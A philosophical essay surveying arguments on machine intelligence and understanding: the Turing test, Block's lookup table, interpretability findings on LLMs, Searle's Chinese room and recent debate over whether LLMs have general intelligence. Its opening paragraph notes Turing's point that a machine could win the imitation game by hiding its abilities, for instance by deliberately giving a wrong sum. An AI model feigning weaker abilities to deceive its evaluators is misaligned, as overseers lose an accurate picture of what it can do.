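Turing recognised that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well anyway. Doing well is therefore meant to be good evidence of thought, but a machine that does badly may still think. A machine can also do better in the game by hiding its abilities, because one that always gave the right answer at once would be easy to identify. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

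LLMs can now pass versions of the Turing test. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when the model had been told to adopt a particular persona. Each interrogator had to choose between the model and a real person, so a perfect imitation would have scored only 50 per cent. The model evidently fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the humans did. Without the persona instruction, it scored well below 50 per cent.

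People are also easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Block says in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Block thinks it is silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are.

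### Block's lookup table

Block therefore improves the test by removing the interrogator's opinion. On the improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. He then argues in his 1981 paper that even this isn't enough:

1. A machine could respond sensibly to anything a person could type in an hour by looking up every reply.
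2. Such a machine would have no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

The machine works because only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour. A huge team of programmers writes a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the person could say next, and so on, producing a branching tree of conversations. When someone types a remark, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the stored reply. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

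Nobody could build Block's machine. If the person chose each of 30 remarks from only 1,000 possibilities, the tree would need about 10⁹⁰ branches, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who claims only that good behaviour and intelligence are different things. But in practice, any machine that converses well about everything must use a method that needs less storage than a table of whole conversations, and its intelligence could lie in that method.

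Block considers the objection that his argument would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers. He replies that programmers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and what it then worked out would be its own achievement. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but anyone who knew his method would not call him a genius.

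Another objection is that Block favours human ways of thinking. He answers by imagining Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour as intelligent, and leaves open how many other ways there are.

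Block's machine lacks even practical understanding, which requires using a concept correctly in new cases. Its programmers have already dealt with every remark it could receive, so none is new to it. Whether a case is new therefore depends on how the system was prepared, and we can't tell that from its answers alone. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a benchmark leaks, because a system may have been trained on the questions.

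### What researchers have found inside LLMs

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table to argue that LLMs aren't intelligent. Once people accept that an unintelligent system could produce good answers, he says, the only remaining question is how large it has to be, and LLMs show that it can be smaller than the universe. But he assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The lookup table is a convincing example of an unintelligent system because everyone knows how it works. We would need to know how an LLM works too before deciding whether it resembles one.

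Researchers can partly find out how a model produces its output by examining the numbers inside it as it runs, and by changing some of them to see how the output changes. A commenter at Leiter Reports points to Anthropic's work on "induction heads". Suppose a text mentions an invented person called Zorvek Palintrope. One part of the model marks each word with the word before it. When "Zorvek" appears again, another part finds the earlier word marked "Zorvek", which is "Palintrope", and makes that word more likely to come next. This procedure is very simple, but it works for names that weren't in the model's training data, so the model isn't just repeating a stored phrase.

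Anthropic's researchers also traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The model had calculated the answer, but its description of the method was wrong. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer, though seldom about written addition.

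Other results are less favourable. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. Its routes were almost always valid, but the street map reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had to take detours. Someone who tested it only on ordinary journeys would have concluded that it knew the city. The result shows that a high score can hide a poor map, though it doesn't show that large LLMs have equally poor maps, because this was a small model trained for one purpose.

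These findings show that LLMs aren't lookup tables, and that the same model sometimes uses general procedures and sometimes patchy substitutes. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, Hector Zenil describes one school that regards LLMs as parrots and another that thinks pattern matching and more data are enough for general intelligence. He used to be somewhere in the middle, but says he now finds the second school more right than he had believed.

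Marcus and his co-authors argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment they mention, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could sort pictures they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors are right that this doesn't show the birds could reason about people, but the birds did have a little practical understanding, limited to sorting photographs. Block's Martians also illustrate that a process can be different without being worse.

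Their other example is a study comparing how people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Marcus and his co-authors treat this as a difference hidden behind matching outputs. But withholding judgement is also an output, so the study seems to show that counting only final verdicts is too coarse a test, and that a better test of behaviour would reveal the difference.

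### The Chinese room

The evidence so far concerns practical understanding, while *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a claim about grasp of meaning. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a person will say no, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's program could give the same answer. Some AI researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

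Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. People outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions and his replies as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is this:

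1. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a program that gives perfect answers in Chinese.
2. That person would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle adds that he would also answer questions in English, equally well, and would know what those meant. The two cases differ in whether he grasps the meaning, which is what he means by understanding. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English well, French less well and German even less. But he says a programmed computer, like his car, understands nothing. On a scale of this kind of understanding, every program would be at zero, however high its test scores.

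John Searle regards brains as machines that can think, and he thinks another machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He objects to the idea that the right program would be enough for thinking, whatever it ran on.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols does. Searle responds that if the man memorised all the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

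That response is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the man had instead memorised a chess program written entirely in numbers. He wouldn't know that he was playing chess, yet someone who converted the numbers into moves might lose to him. His ignorance therefore doesn't settle what the system can do. Searle can reply that playing well isn't the same as knowing what a bishop is. The example shows that the system could have practical understanding that the man lacks, but it doesn't show whether the system grasps meaning.

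According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms, because its symbols would then be connected with actual hamburgers. Searle says that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. Others suggest a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replies that it would copy only the pattern of signals and not whatever in a brain produces understanding. Many functionalists would reject this reply because they believe that the pattern itself produces understanding.

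The thought experiment also makes the program seem much simpler than a real one. Running even GPT-3 by hand would take thousands of years for each word. The man would certainly not learn Chinese that way, but it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such an enormous process understands as a whole.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 about systems that learn from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never seen the things they write about, so it has no useful answer when the other person asks how to fight off an angry bear with some sticks. Unlike Searle's argument, this one makes a prediction about behaviour that fits present LLMs badly. They can give sensible advice about bears because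 people have written so much about them. Bender and Koller can still say that an LLM doesn't know what a bear is, but that is a claim about its grasp of meaning, which the bear example no longer tests.

### The argument that LLMs are already intelligent

Chen and colleagues argue that current LLMs have general intelligence, by which they mean abilities across many subjects and strong performance within them. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts whatever would best account for the evidence:

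1. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. LLMs now show behaviour of the same kind, often at a higher level than most people.
3. General intelligence is the best explanation in both cases.

Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence rather than a single test, according to Johnson, who reported on the article for their university. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third because hardly any people reach it.

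They answer many objections by pointing out that people have the same limitation. They respond to the objection that LLMs make things up by noting that people have false memories. They grant that LLMs need far more examples than a child does, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as a master who took one year. They compare LLMs, which don't set their own goals, to the oracle at Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it. The chess example assumes that intelligence is skill, so it fails if intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, as Chollet holds.

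Several philosophers writing at Daily Nous found these answers too quick. Daniel Story notes that the article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later calls it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve a body. The article gives Stephen Hawking as an example of a mind that hardly moved, but Will Conner points out that Hawking was an embodied person with goals of his own. The article also defines a model of the world as the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects that this is practical understanding and doesn't answer Searle.

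Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism. Others at Daily Nous call it behaviourism, the view that intelligence is just a matter of how a system behaves. It doesn't have to be either, because Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, much as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without thinking that the infection is the fever.

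But the strength of this sort of evidence depends on what else one knows. Maudlin compares it to shopping for fruit, where a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a shop known to sell wax apples. A person who solves an olympiad problem hasn't read a large part of the internet, but an LLM has, so testers have to rule out leaked questions and narrow shortcuts before they infer a broad ability. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of broad ability in a model than in a person, and saying so isn't mere bias. It is still evidence, and it becomes stronger as models solve problems that nobody had solved before.

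Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks that inference to the best explanation is the wrong method altogether. He first objects to defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which is circular if those are the tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. Skill at mathematics and language follows from that capacity, just as water is clear and liquid because it is H₂O.

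He then compares AI to stage magic. Nobody weighs the evidence on whether Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, because their methods are sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers similarly respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so better results are only a better imitation.

Feser is right that a definition has to allow for imitation, as the lookup table shows. His comparison with gold helps him less, because a chemist can tell gold from pyrite by further tests, and Feser offers no test that would tell real reasoning from a perfect imitation. His point about symbols also applies to neurons, which respond to chemicals and voltages, not meanings. Feser can accept this because he doesn't think the human intellect is purely physical. Someone who does would have to explain why brains can get from physical signals to meaning but computers can't. A commenter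 on his post adds that a machine that made revolutionary discoveries without human help would matter enormously, whatever it was called.

Bender's objection is more fundamental than these, because she considers human intelligence too ill-defined to compare anything with. The philosopher P. D. Magnus takes a milder position in *Turing cycles*. He calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of related abilities, so the answer to whether AI has it is partly yes, partly no, and complicated. He also notes that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which people associate with superintelligence or C-3PO, although their article says it means neither.

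Magnus's description fits the evidence about unevenness better than a plain yes. It also helps with animals. No octopus, crow or human baby reaches even the lowest of the three tiers, because that tier requires conversation. Chen and colleagues didn't design the tiers to rank animals, and they say that minds needn't resemble human ones. But if the tiers measured amounts of intelligence, a crow that makes a tool to reach food would have no more intelligence than a stone.
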